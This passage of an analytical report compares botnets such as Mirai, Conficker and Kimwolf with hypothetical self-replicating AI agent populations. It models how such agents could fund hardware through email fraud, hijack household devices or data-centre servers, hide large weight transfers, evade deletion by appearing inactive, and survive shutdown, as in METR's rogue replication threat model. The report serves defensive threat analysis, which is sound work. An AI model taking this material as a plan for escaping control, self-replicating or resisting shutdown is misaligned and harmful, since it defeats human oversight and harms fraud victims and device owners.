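| Business customers, no notice (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

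The 92 per cent in the top row describes about 37 of 40 quarantined customers at one provider, who were clean within 14 days. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, wrongly cites it as the share of the whole Mirai botnet that internet providers cleaned up in that time. Of the customers who were not notified, 74 per cent were clean by the same deadline, so quarantine added about 18 percentage points. It also cut the median infection from almost three days to about one. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but not overwhelmingly (p = 0.036). Email made no measurable difference.

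Much of the natural clean-up was probably due to restarts, which remove Mirai from a device. Restarts don't explain why so few infections returned. In the laboratory, Çetin and colleagues restarted seven vulnerable devices and reconnected them to the internet, and six caught Mirai again within an hour on average. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers in the earlier group showed another infection over five months. Many quarantined customers said they had unplugged a device, which would help, but about a third said they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which would have no effect on a camera. The researchers say they have no good explanation for the low reinfection rate among customers who received no notice.

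Quarantine also depends on detection. On a typical day, the list the provider used included only about a tenth of the infected customers the researchers detected by monitoring traffic to unused internet addresses. Wider coverage would cost providers money and bring them little in return. Noroozian's *Can ISPs Help Mitigate IoT Malware* also concludes that quarantine works but is costly. Some quarantined customers could not work, and a few threatened to cancel their contracts. Still, more than 87 per cent of the Mirai infections that Çetin and colleagues traced worldwide were on consumer broadband networks, so providers are well placed to act if somebody pays or requires them to.

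### When an infection spreads and when it dies out

Marek's cameras grew or shrank according to whether new infections outnumbered losses. A standard epidemic model applies the same idea continuously and adds a limit on how many devices there are to infect:

d*I*/d*t* = *βI*(1 − *I*/*N*) − *γI*

Here *I* is the number of infected devices, *t* is time in days, and *N* is the number of devices the malware could infect. The infection rate *β* (beta) is the number of new infections each infected device causes per day while almost every other device is still clean. The removal rate *γ* (gamma) is the rate at which infected devices become clean, as a fraction per day. The term 1 − *I*/*N* is the share of devices still uninfected, and it slows the spread as targets run out. The model assumes that a cleaned device can be infected again, as the Honeynet Project reported happening to Conficker computers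 after a restart.

When few devices are infected, 1 − *I*/*N* is close to 1 and the equation becomes d*I*/d*t* ≈ (*β* − *γ*)*I*. The infection then grows exponentially if *β* is greater than *γ*. If *β* is equal to or smaller than *γ*, the number of infected devices falls, because removals always outnumber new infections. An infection that spreads eventually levels off at *N*(1 − *γ*/*β*) devices, where new infections equal removals. Mozi's steady total and short infections resemble this balance.

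These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real AI system. Suppose an infection doubles every 5 days when nobody removes it. Then e^(5*β*) = 2, so *β* is about 0.139 a day. Suppose also that every provider quarantines its infected customers and removes 92 per cent of infections within 14 days, as in the Mirai study. Without reinfection, 8 per cent would be left, so e^(−14*γ*) = 0.08 and *γ* is about 0.180 a day. Removal is faster than infection, so the population shrinks by about 4 per cent a day and halves about every 17 days.

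Now suppose that half the devices are with providers that do nothing, and that no device there ever gets cleaned. If infections spread evenly, half of all new ones land in each group. While infections are still rare, the quarantined group *I*₁ and the neglected group *I*₂ change as follows:

d*I*₁/d*t* = (*β*/2)(*I*₁ + *I*₂) − *γI*₁

d*I*₂/d*t* = (*β*/2)(*I*₁ + *I*₂)

The two groups soon grow at the same rate, ½(*β* − *γ* + √(*β*² + *γ*²)), or about 0.093 a day. The total doubles about every 7.5 days, compared with 5 days if no provider acted. Quarantining half the devices slows the infection but does not stop it, because the neglected half keeps reinfecting the rest.

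The assumption that nothing in the neglected half ever gets cleaned is pessimistic. In the Mirai study, 74 per cent of customers who received no notice became clean within 14 days, which gives a removal rate of about 0.096 a day. If the neglected half cleaned up at that rate, the total would double only about every 57 days, and it would start to shrink once roughly two thirds of devices were with providers that used quarantine. The spread in this example therefore depends heavily on how often people restart their devices.

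Even the result for universal quarantine is fragile. If three fewer of the 40 customers had become clean, the rate would have been 85 per cent, *γ* would have been slightly below *β*, and the infection would have grown. Even at the observed rate of 92 per cent, it would have grown if it doubled in less than about 3.8 days. The constant removal rate is also a simplification. In the study, 88 per cent of the customers who got the improved notice were clean within five days, and the rest took much longer.

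Asghari and colleagues tried epidemic models on Conficker and decided against them. The basic models assume constant rates, which is unrealistic over six years, and for some countries quite different combinations of rates fitted the data equally well. Their figure of 0.009 a week is a net decline, with new infections already subtracted, so it cannot be used as *γ*. The epidemic model is better at showing which quantities defenders need to change than at predicting how many devices will be infected next year.

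### If the malware could adapt

Conficker did not change after May 2009. Defenders had years to study the same program, and the patch that blocked its main way into computers came out before the worm did. Mozi still relies on flaws that were public by 2022. Both lasted a long time, which suggests that a population of AI agents would not need to adapt to persist if enough people left their devices unprotected.

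Adaptation could make such a population much harder to shrink. Agents that found new flaws, or worked out how to run on new types of device, would raise *β* and probably *N*. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, argue that patching known flaws can halt a traditional worm, whereas their worm devises an attack for each target. The infection rate could also climb over time if each copy left its successors notes on what had worked. Agents could lower *γ* by hiding from providers or by surviving restarts. Surviving restarts would not require AI, and Çetin and colleagues expected clean-up rates to fall once ordinary malware could do it.

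In the illustration, a rise in *β* of only about 30 per cent, or a fall in *γ* of only about 23 per cent, would be enough to stop universal quarantine from shrinking the population. But the starting values might be more favourable to defenders than they were for Mirai. A model would be slow to copy and start up, which would lower *β*, and its hardware needs would lower *N*. Owners may also notice a device working at full capacity, and providers would have more reason to deal with an active threat than with a dead botnet.

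Conficker is a poor guide to the harm an AI agent population might do. Its most profitable known use, the fake antivirus scheme, depended on operators sending the infected computers a new program. Once the working group blocked that channel, millions of infected computers did little except look for others to infect. Self-hosted agents can act without orders, so they could go on doing damage.

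## Evidence on money: profit as a weak point and as a restraint

Almost every botnet described so far existed to make money. Defenders could therefore target the money as well as the servers and malware, and operators had some reasons to limit the damage they did. An AI agent population might have no interest in making money but could still need it.

### How botnets earn

Some botnets steal directly, as GameOver Zeus did from bank accounts. Others sell something to their victims. Nearly one million people bought Conficker's fake antivirus program, which brought in between $50 million and $100 million. Many operators instead sell services to other criminals, such as denial-of-service attacks, spam, or traffic relays through infected devices.

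All of these leave traces an operator cannot avoid. Stolen money has to arrive in some account, and an operator who sells floods has to advertise, take payments and answer complaints. Payment records were among the evidence that connected Butler to Kimwolf.

Spam is the best-measured example. On 27 October 2010 the Grum botnet sent an email advertising Viagra. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced the companies and servers behind it. The email linked to a web address registered nine days earlier with a Russian company. The shop's website ran on a machine in Brazil and its payment page on one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the order arrived ten days later from a supplier in Chennai, India.

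Different criminals ran different parts of this chain. Botnet operators commonly rented their botnets to spammers, who worked for online shops on commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. The companies behind the shops, known as affiliate programs, arranged payment and shipping.

### Three banks

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know which part of this chain would be hardest for the criminals to replace. They gathered nearly a billion spam links between August and October 2010, visited the websites, and picked out the shops that sold medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software. These shops belonged to 45 affiliate programs and store brands.

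The researchers bought goods to identify each shop's bank, since visiting a shop does not reveal it. They attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card, and routed their connections through places near the delivery address so that the shops' fraud checks would not reject the orders. The card issuer gave them the transaction records, which identified the shop's bank. Of the 120 purchases, 76 were authorised and 56 went through to final payment. Nearly half of the failures involved one group of shops, whose operators may have become suspicious of so many orders.

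The 76 authorised purchases went through only 13 banks. Shops in the same program almost always used the same bank, so the researchers could infer which banks served the sites where they had bought nothing. They estimated that three banks handled the payments for more than 95 per cent of the goods the spam advertised.

Other parts of the chain were also concentrated, but they were easier to replace. One Russian company had registered almost 40 per cent of the web addresses. A new address cost less than $1 in bulk, and a thousand hijacked computers in Western countries cost about $200. A new merchant account took days or weeks to open, and the researchers could not find even a middleman who would provide one in under five days. Over another four months of orders, many of the programs changed banks, but only one of the banks they used was new to the study.

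Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to a list of banks. A modest number of undercover purchases could update the list faster than the sellers could open new accounts. They did not test this, and they expected significant political difficulties, but they thought it more promising than putting pressure on the sellers' own banks, which would be slow and might have no legal basis in those banks' countries.

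The result covers three kinds of goods in one period, all paid for by card, and criminals have other ways to collect money. Cryptocurrency was the main payment channel for investment and tech-support scams in 2025, according to CyberScoop, and card networks can't block those payments. Even when a block works, it hurts the botnet's operator only indirectly, because an operator who loses spammers as customers can rent the machines to people who want to launch denial-of-service attacks.

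### How profit restrains operators

The spam shops were surprisingly honest. All but seven of the 56 paid orders arrived, and the researchers found no malware in the pirated software. Levchenko and colleagues point out that a shop that didn't deliver would lose repeat customers and face refund claims that could endanger its access to card payments. Most shops also told the card network correctly what kind of goods they sold, perhaps because Visa imposed large fines on banks when the shops they served lied about it.

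Marek, the invented camera hijacker, has similar reasons for caution. Suppose he earns $10,000 a month by renting out his cameras as relays and could earn another $5,000 by selling floods. Relays alone carry a 1 per cent risk of arrest each month, adding floods raises it to 4 per cent, and he would pay $300,000 to stay out of prison. Relays alone are then worth $10,000 − 0.01 × $300,000 = $7,000 a month to him, and relays with floods are worth $15,000 − 0.04 × $300,000 = $3,000, so he should not sell floods. If the police raise the monthly risk to 4 per cent for relays alone and 7 per cent with floods, he loses on both and should quit.

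Some operators have quit under pressure. TrickBot's operators shut down their own servers after sixteen months of pressure from companies and police, but much of the group stayed in cybercrime. Fear of being caught probably also led Jha to publish Mirai's code, which did more harm because others could use it to build their own botnets.

Profit is also an unreliable restraint. Floods attract attention, and the people who sell them often seem to enjoy the notoriety. Kimwolf's operators taunted their pursuers and took part in record-breaking attacks. Operators who rent out relays or steal quietly have more reason to be careful.

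### Wanting money and needing it

Deterrence works on Marek because he wants money, fears prison and can save himself by stopping. A population of AI agents might pursue neither money nor freedom, in which case the police could not change its behaviour by threatening to take either away. Its agents might still act to prevent their own shutdown, but threatening to shut them down would have little effect if defenders intended to delete every copy anyway, because the agents would gain nothing from restraint.

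Botnet history may also understate how hard it would be to bargain with rogue AI. Mirai's creators helped the FBI with other cases and received probation, a deal that was useful to both sides. It is not clear who could make such a deal for a population of AI agents, or whether copies on other machines would keep to it.

An agent that rents its hardware needs money, whatever its goals are. It must receive that money and then spend it, and other people can interfere with both steps.

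### Can an agent pay for its own computer?

In 2024 Segerie and Gedeon, two researchers at the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that AI agents able to earn more than their computing costs could multiply exponentially. If a GPU costs $1 an hour, an agent that reliably earns more than that can rent a second GPU and run a copy of itself there, and the two copies can then pay for more. Segerie and Gedeon expected the growth to level off eventually. They had no example of an agent that could earn money and copy itself this way. Their evidence was that GPT-4 had managed a few of METR's replication tasks, though not robustly.

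Not all of an agent's earnings will reach a hardware company, so the calculation must include the share that does. Let *r* be what the agents earn per GPU-hour, *c* the rent per GPU-hour, and *s* the share of earnings they can turn into accepted payments. If they spend everything on rent, a population with *N* GPUs this month can rent *N* × *sr*/*c* GPUs next month. It grows if *sr* is greater than *c*.

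The $1 price was low for the best hardware of the time. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts one-year contracts for an H100 at $2.20 to $2.50 an hour in the second quarter of 2024. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that completed rentals averaged $2.74 in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If agents earned $4 per GPU-hour, paid $2.74 and could spend everything they earned, their population would grow by 46 per cent a month. If frozen accounts and money launderers took 40 per cent of their earnings, they would have only $2.40 to spend for each GPU-hour used, and the population would shrink by about 12 per cent a month. Defenders who cannot prevent the crime could still stop the growth by making the money hard to use.

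Business email compromise is a plausible source of income for such agents. A criminal poses as a manager or supplier by email and persuades an employee to transfer money to the wrong account. The work is mostly research and writing convincing messages, which language models can do. Victims reported losing about $3 billion to it in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's internet crime complaint centre.

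Suppose a population took $100 million a year this way, or about 3 per cent of those losses. A year has 8,760 hours, so at $2 per GPU-hour, roughly the price of a one-year contract in late 2024, the money would keep this many H100s running:

$100,000,000 ÷ ($2 × 8,760) ≈ 5,700

At $2.74 the number falls to about 4,200, and at the advertised $3.53 to about 3,200. Even if the agents took all $3 billion, they could rent only about 125,000 at $2.74. Long before they took that much, they would be competing with each other and with human criminals for the same victims.

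Reported losses are also only a rough guide to income. Criminals lose some of the money when banks freeze transfers, and they pay the people who move it. But many victims never report their losses to the FBI, especially outside the United States.

The FBI has since begun to count fraud that involves AI. Its report on 2025 recorded 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. The average loss was about $40,000 per complaint, enough to rent one H100 for 20 months at $2.74 an hour. These figures show that fraud with AI makes money, but not that an agent can do everything alone, from sending the first email to paying the cloud bill, because people can use AI for one part of a fraud and do the rest themselves.

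The cost of running the model is unlikely to stop an agent. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026) estimates that running an open-weight model on rented hardware costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) if the hardware is always busy. If one attempted fraud took a million tokens, 100,000 attempts would cost at most $35,000, and a single success of average size would pay for all of them. An agent whose hardware sat idle part of the time could pay much more per token, but a low success rate could still cover the cost. Finding victims and moving the money seem harder than paying for the model.

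Even an AI population with money might not be able to get the hardware. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that by March 2026 prices for one-year H100 contracts had risen almost 40 per cent from their October 2025 low, and GPUs for immediate rental were sold out. A population would have had to outbid AI companies that urgently needed the same machines.

### Is paying easier to block than stealing?

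Sceptics of the growth argument reply that although fraud is hard to stop, it is not hard to stop agents from paying for hardware. Criminals can approach millions of potential victims, more than the police can protect. But agents that want to rent thousands of GPUs have to use a limited number of companies, any of which can ask who the customer is and refuse. Renting gets harder as the population grows, because more GPUs mean larger bills and more accounts that somebody might question. Defenders may also be able to stop the money before it reaches a cloud company. CyberScoop reports that business email fraud mostly uses wire transfers, which pass through at least one bank.

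The spam study gives this reply some support, since it showed that a criminal business with an almost unlimited supply of machines could still depend on a handful of banks. But those banks were few because most banks would not knowingly accept such customers, and because Visa and Mastercard could punish the ones that did. Renting GPUs is an ordinary purchase, and no organisation has the same power over the companies that rent them out. The median advertised price above came from 34 providers. If 4,200 H100s were spread evenly among them, each would supply about 120, which might look like demand from a few ordinary start-ups.

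Agents could also pay people to open accounts or buy GPUs for them. The police could arrest these helpers, but the helpers might not know whom they were working for. So the reply is stronger against large populations than against small ones. It gives good reason to doubt that agents could rent tens of thousands of GPUs unnoticed, but they could probably rent a few dozen unnoticed today unless cloud companies checked their customers much more closely.

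### When the hardware is stolen

All of this assumes that agents pay for their machines. If they hijack them instead, *c* is close to zero, and blocking payments achieves almost nothing. Growth then depends on how fast the agents can infect machines and how fast owners clean them, as it did for Conficker and Mozi. Agents that steal also have no customers, so they don't need to advertise or take payments, and investigators lose the kind of evidence that helped to identify Butler.

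A provider-dependent agent can also steal its computing power. Thieves used a stolen METR API key to consume about $600,000 of AI credits, according to GajShield's *Attackers steal METR API key and consume AI credits worth about 600000*. That sum would rent 25 H100s for a year at $2.74 an hour each. But a provider can cancel a stolen key as soon as somebody notices the bill, so an agent relying on stolen keys would have to keep finding new ones.

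Theft also brings back one of the restraints on botnet operators. An agent on a hijacked server needs the server to keep working and its owner not to investigate, just as Marek needs his cameras online. Segerie and Gedeon expect selection to favour agents that avoid deletion, for example by appearing inactive. Such caution might protect the machine's owner, but it would not protect anyone else and would make the agents harder to find.

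An AI agent population is harder to deter than a botnet operator because it has no profit motive, and this is true whether the agents rent, buy or hijack their hardware. The need for money helps defenders only against agents that rent or buy hardware, and it helps less as hijacking gets easier. Agents that hijack hardware still have to find machines powerful enough to run their model, and those are much scarcer than Marek's cameras.

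## Calculations of the hardware an AI population would need

Marek's program runs on almost anything because it is small. Compiled copies of Mirai are typically around 100 kilobytes, smaller than an ordinary phone photo, and they ran on cameras, video recorders and routers with very little memory. But a self-hosted agent needs a whole model on its hardware. The model's size determines which machines can run it, how long it takes to copy to a new machine and how much network traffic the copying creates.

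### From parameters to gigabytes

The numbers in a model's weights are called parameters, and the memory they take up is roughly:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can round the parameters to 4 bits, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size and makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, a model with 26 billion parameters needs 26 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13 billion bytes, or 13 GB. Sending the file at 10 megabits a second would take 10,400 seconds, or about 2.9 hours. Sending Mirai at the same speed would take less than a tenth of a second.

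| Program | Size | Time to send at 10 Mbit/s | Smallest hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | about 0.1 MB | under 0.1 seconds | A camera or router |
| Model with 1 billion parameters, 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 7 minutes | One TV box |
| Model with 9 billion, 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 1 hour | Two TV boxes with 4 GB each, or a gaming card with 8 GB |
| Model with 26 billion, 4 bits | 13 GB | 2.9 hours | Several TV boxes, or one graphics card with 16 GB |
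| GLM-5.2 (744 billion), 4 bits | 372 GB | 3.4 days | Five H100s with 80 GB each |

These sizes are minimums. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with a billion parameters on a cheap single-board computer. Its 4-bit file took up 768 MB, while the formula gives 500 MB. Such files usually keep some parameters at higher precision. The model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and the device needs some for its own software.

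The memory a model needs depends on its total number of parameters, but its speed depends mainly on how many it uses for each token. Gemma 4 26B, a Google model, is a "mixture of experts", which means it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It runs much faster than most models of its size, but a device still has to store all 26 billion parameters.

### Would anyone notice the transfer?

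Security specialists often object that copying a file this large would reveal the agents. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes one of them, Watkins, as saying that "replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network". Experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins also said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

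This is convincing for the largest models and for monitored networks, but less so for a small model in a private home. Streaming a film in 4K uses roughly 7 GB an hour, so a television box that downloads 13 GB uses about as much data as it would to play one long film. Uploading 13 GB would be more unusual, since television boxes normally upload very little. But Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the October report from Anthropic, note that a new host could download the weights from a public site instead. The site could refuse suspicious requests, although popular open-weight models are available from many places.

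The provider in the Mirai quarantine study did not know about most of its infected customers. A large download gives providers another clue, but someone still has to look for it and act on it.

### Fifteen television boxes

The best evidence on what household devices can do comes from a test in Zhou and Freeman's report. They bought 15 unbranded Android television boxes for about $55 each, or $825 in total, connected them to one local network, and ran Gemma 4 26B across all of them. Each box had 4 GB of memory according to Tom's Hardware, or between 1 and 4 GB according to Centrum.cz, so no single box could have held the model.

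The researchers split the model up themselves, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Each box handled two layers. To produce one token, the first box ran its layers and sent the result to the second box, and so on to the fifteenth. The boxes then repeated the process for the next token.

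Together the boxes generated 0.39 tokens a second, or one token every 2.6 seconds. At that rate, a short paragraph takes several minutes. In a day they could write about 34,000 tokens, the length of a short book, but an agent uses many of its tokens on planning, commands and error messages rather than finished text.

The local network increased the speed by keeping handovers between the boxes short. If the 15 boxes were in 15 different homes and each handover took an extra 50 milliseconds, every token would take about 0.75 seconds longer and the speed would fall to 0.30 tokens a second. With an extra 200 milliseconds per handover, which is plausible if the traffic passes through relays, the speed would fall to 0.18 tokens a second.

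Boxes in real homes also drop out. In the Mirai study, half the infections among customers who received no notice were gone within 66 hours. If hijacked television boxes dropped out at a steady rate with the same median, a group of 15 would typically lose its first member after about four and a half hours. 华尔街见闻 writes that unplugging any one box would not affect the network. That is true of a fleet with thousands of groups, but the box's own group would stop until it found a replacement and loaded the missing layers there. Agents could prepare for this by keeping spare copies of each layer, which uses more boxes, or by saving their files so that the files survive a restart. Mirai did not survive restarts, so the agents may drop out more slowly than it did.

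Zhou and Freeman used the boxes' speed and the number of tokens that models had needed to set up inference in other experiments to estimate how long a box would take to set up inference on another box. They did not have any box do this. Tom's Hardware reports estimates of 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller Chinese model, and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. At 0.39 tokens a second, Gemma's range corresponds to 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. These estimates cover only the installation and exclude the time needed to find a target, break in and transfer the weights.

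### A fleet the size of Kimwolf

To see what this could amount to on a large scale, Zhou and Freeman imagined a fleet as big as Kimwolf, with some two million devices. If every 15 devices ran one copy of Gemma, the fleet would have:

2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000 copies

By one estimate, a botnet of two million hijacked devices has the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100-equivalents. That is equal to five data-centre servers, which commonly hold eight H100s each. METR's figure for a large rogue AI population is 10,000 H100s, about 250 times as much.

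The press figures for the fleet's output do not quite match. 华尔街见闻 gives it as 80,000 tokens a second, but 133,000 copies at 0.39 tokens a second produce only about 52,000. Reaching 80,000 would take 0.6 tokens a second per copy, about 50% faster than the boxes ran in the test. The higher figure may assume that boxes work on other text while waiting for their turn, but that is a guess. If 80,000 tokens a second is the output of 40 H100s, then 52,000 is the output of 26, so both figures are consistent with "no more than about 40".

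The size of the groups matters more. Five boxes with 4 GB each have a total of 20 GB, which might be enough for Gemma and the boxes' own software. Kimwolf's two million devices could then run 400,000 copies, and each copy should be no slower than before because the boxes work one after another. But Tom's Hardware calls 4 GB a relative luxury for a device this cheap. Many of the devices probably had less, and some could not have been used at all.

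Anyone could also legally rent forty H100s for about $79,000 a month, at the October price of $2.74 an hour each. At that price, the computing power of each of the two million devices is worth about 4 cents a month. Marek would earn far more by renting out the same boxes as relays or using them for floods, so a botnet operator has little reason to build such a fleet for its computing power. The fleet might still be useful to agents without an operator, because they could use the boxes without paying a cloud company or showing it identification.

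### How fast could it grow?

Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 agent-years, even at the fastest setup time of 28 hours. Many agents can share that work, because every new copy can help make the next ones. After 17 doublings, one copy would become more than 130,000.

The doubling time depends on whether an agent has to solve the same problem again for each box. If it works out the installation once and repeats it on the other 14 boxes with an ordinary script, the doubling time is roughly Gemma's setup time of 71 to 150 hours, which agrees with Zhou and Freeman, who expect a doubling time "of days". Seventeen doublings then take 50 to 106 days. But if every box takes the agent 28 hours, as in the Tom's Hardware calculation, a group of 15 takes 17.5 days and the fleet takes about ten months.

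Both versions leave out the loss of machines over time. In the Mirai study, devices whose owners received no notice became clean at a rate that would halve an infected population in about a week. At that rate, the agents in the slow version, which need 17.5 days to double, would die out even if defenders did nothing.

The fast version could survive, depending on what internet providers did. In the earlier epidemic example, quarantine by every provider stopped any infection that took longer than about 92 hours (3.8 days) to double. Gemma's estimated range lies on both sides of that limit, and Qwen's 28 to 51 hours is well below it. Slow agents therefore can't be assumed harmless, but they would spread much more slowly than the infections defenders are used to. Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes. If agents doubled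 every few days, companies would have weeks to find out how they were getting in and block that route before the fleet became large.

### Does it matter if the copies are slow?

Zhou and Freeman accept that household replicators would be slow, but they think such a population would still be "challenging to shut down, since there's no centralized point to shut off", and that it could work out how to use unfamiliar devices by itself. Cybernews quotes their comparison of one possible form of this population to a "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured hardware.

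The lack of an off switch would make an AI population harder to stop, but botnets already posed this difficulty. GameOver Zeus and Mozi also had no central server, and police still broke up GameOver Zeus. In this respect, an AI population on household devices would be about as hard to eradicate as the worst botnets, because in both cases the owners do not fix their devices.

With today's models, such a population would still depend on a central server. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's replication trials, ran on a separate server because the emulated devices could not hold it. If defenders found and disconnected that server, the devices would be left with small models that could not keep spreading. Zhou and Freeman expect models small enough for cheap hardware to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026, if they keep improving at their historical rate. However,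 the projection is based on an index of general ability and does not cover speed.

In the meantime, slow copies could commit email fraud, one of the few crimes that suit them, because victims do not expect an immediate reply. In the earlier example, an attempted fraud took a million tokens. One group of boxes would need 30 days for each attempt, but the whole fleet could make around 135,000 attempts a month. If one in a thousand succeeded and brought in $40,000, the average loss in the FBI's figures on AI fraud, the fleet would steal about $5.4 million a month. The success rate is invented, and moving the money would still be a problem. The total would be small next to the $3 billion that victims lose each year to business email fraud, though still serious for the people it was stolen from.

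Slow copies would be much worse at defending themselves. Kimwolf's operators repaired their botnet within hours or days. A group of television boxes generates 34,000 tokens a day, fewer than the estimated number Gemma needs for a single installation. Thousands of groups could divide a problem among themselves, but many steps in fixing a broken system depend on the result of the previous step. Defenders who changed something every day could probably stay ahead of such a population if they could reach its devices.

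### What would change the sums

Television boxes are close to the worst hardware that can run a useful model, and agents could also use better machines. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* describes a hobbyist's tests of graphics cards that data centres had thrown out. Gemma 4 26B generated more than 70 tokens a second on two used V100 cards, which cost $437 together. A circuit board, a power supply and one processor bring the total to about $824, excluding memory, storage, case and cooling. That is almost exactly the price of Anthropic's 15 boxes, and the machine is about 180 times as fast.

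At 70 tokens a second, the 100,000 to 210,000 tokens Gemma would need for an installation would take 24 to 50 minutes instead of three to six days. About 740 such machines would match the output of the whole hypothetical fleet of two million devices, so an attacker who had the choice would look for them first.

A good gaming computer has similar abilities to a pair of old data-centre cards, which few homes have. The memory formula suggests that Gemma fits at 4 bits on one card with 16 GB, with little room for anything else, and comfortably on an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB. Qwen3.6 35B, another mixture-of-experts model, needs 17.5 GB and would also fit on the RTX 4090. The hobbyist ran it at 4 bits on two V100s and got 105 tokens a second with a short working text and 77 with a very long one. Models that use all their parameters for every token were far slower. The 27-billion-parameter version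 of Qwen3.6 ran at 24 tokens a second on three cards.

Owners of gaming computers are more likely than owners of television boxes to notice an infection, because a graphics card at full load is loud and games stop running properly. They also switch their computers off at night. Gaming computers are better protected too, since Windows installs security updates by default. But Conficker lasted for years on Windows computers whose owners had not updated them, so a small share of neglected machines could be enough to run an AI population.

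The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported on prototype malware that needed no outside infrastructure because it used a language model on the victim's own computer. The malware's developer said that the technique was limited to high-end machines, such as his gaming desktop, and new laptops with built-in AI chips. A year ago, these were the only realistic targets outside data centres. If manufacturers start to ship most computers with a capable model installed, this type of malware would not have to carry any weights, which would eliminate the multi-gigabyte transfer that is one of the clearest signs of infection.

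Smaller models would help agents in a similar way. If a model with 4 billion parameters could do what GLM-5.2 does now, it would need 2 GB at 4 bits, fit on a single television box with 4 GB, and take 27 minutes to send. Two million such boxes could then run two million copies instead of 133,000, and unplugging a box would stop only the copy on it. Models of this size are still far from matching GLM-5.2. Saxton gave his billion-parameter model three rules and a list of three devices in his home that it was allowed to control. It followed the rules but then switched on a garage light that was not on the list and that he does not own.

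The biggest change might come from using the model less. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and a model steps in only when something unexpected happens. A hybrid needs the slow, compute-intensive reasoning once per type of device rather than once per device. If two million devices were of 500 types and each type took 51 hours to work out, the total would be about three agent-years instead of 6,300. The finished attack could then spread as fast as any other worm, and most infected devices would never hold a model. This is close to the AI botnet that Bailey expects, and it would bring back some of a botnet's weaknesses. Defenders would benefit from finding the few machines that run the model, because without them the other devices could only repeat attacks that had already been worked out.

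Data-centre hardware would make the biggest difference, and Zhou and Freeman call it "a clear, high-value target". A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, and GLM-5.2 needs 372 GB at 4 bits, so agents there would not have to wait for small models to improve. Five such servers equal the television-box fleet. Within a data centre, a link of 10 gigabits a second would copy the model in about five minutes. The fraud income in the earlier example, $100 million a year, would pay for 4,200 H100s, or about a hundred times the fleet.

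### How much hardware helps against each population

Defenders have a considerable advantage against agents in data centres because of the hardware the agents need. A botnet like Kimwolf runs on millions of devices whose owners are unaware of it, while agents with the same computing power as the imaginary fleet would occupy a few servers owned by companies that have staff, keep logs and measure electricity use. Those companies can switch a server off in seconds once they know which one, but five servers are easy to overlook among thousands. The advantage grows with the population. Agents that wanted 10,000 H100s would need 1,250 servers, and someone would be much more likely to ask who was using them.

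On household devices, hardware currently makes AI agents weaker and slower than a botnet of the same size. They take days to spread, they stop when a box drops out, and two million of them have very little computing power in total. These limits make it easier to keep their number down and prevent serious harm. They do almost nothing to make the agents easier to eradicate, because the vulnerable boxes are the same ones Kimwolf used and their owners are no more likely to replace them. Hardware would slow the agents much less on gaming computers, and in a hybrid it would barely slow the devices that only run ordinary code.

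Provider-dependent agents avoid these limits because the company supplies the hardware. The program on the hijacked device can be nearly as small as Mirai, and a million tokens of text is only about 4 MB, so neither the device's memory use nor its traffic would reveal the agent. Unless the agents can switch to another provider or a model of their own, their weakness is the company's server, which acts as a command server that the defenders control.

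## Arguments over whether that hardware could be found and cut off

Nobody has yet had to hunt down a self-sustaining population of AI agents, so no takedown record shows whether defenders could find its hardware and cut it off. The arguments therefore rest on reasoning, much of which depends on facts about chip sales, cloud companies and laws. Some of those facts have changed since people first made the arguments.

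### METR's argument that shutdown would fail

In November 2024 Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes of METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which argues that a shutdown could well fail. The argument assumes a series of events. A capable model first gets out of human control, because somebody steals it, publishes it or fails to contain it. Its agents then make money and use it to acquire GPUs. They spread over so many hidden clusters that the authorities cannot close most of them, and the population grows large enough to do serious harm. Clymer, Wijk and Barnes had in mind about 10,000 H100-equivalents as a large population.

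Agents could rent, buy or hijack GPUs, or pay people to rent or buy them on their behalf. To prevent all of this, a government would have to control shops, cloud companies and private sales at once, and other countries could undo its work by keeping looser rules. The cost is not prohibitive either. At the October 2026 rental price, 10,000 H100s cost about $240 million a year, which is 8 per cent of what victims reported losing to business email fraud in 2025. METR also had this kind of income in mind.

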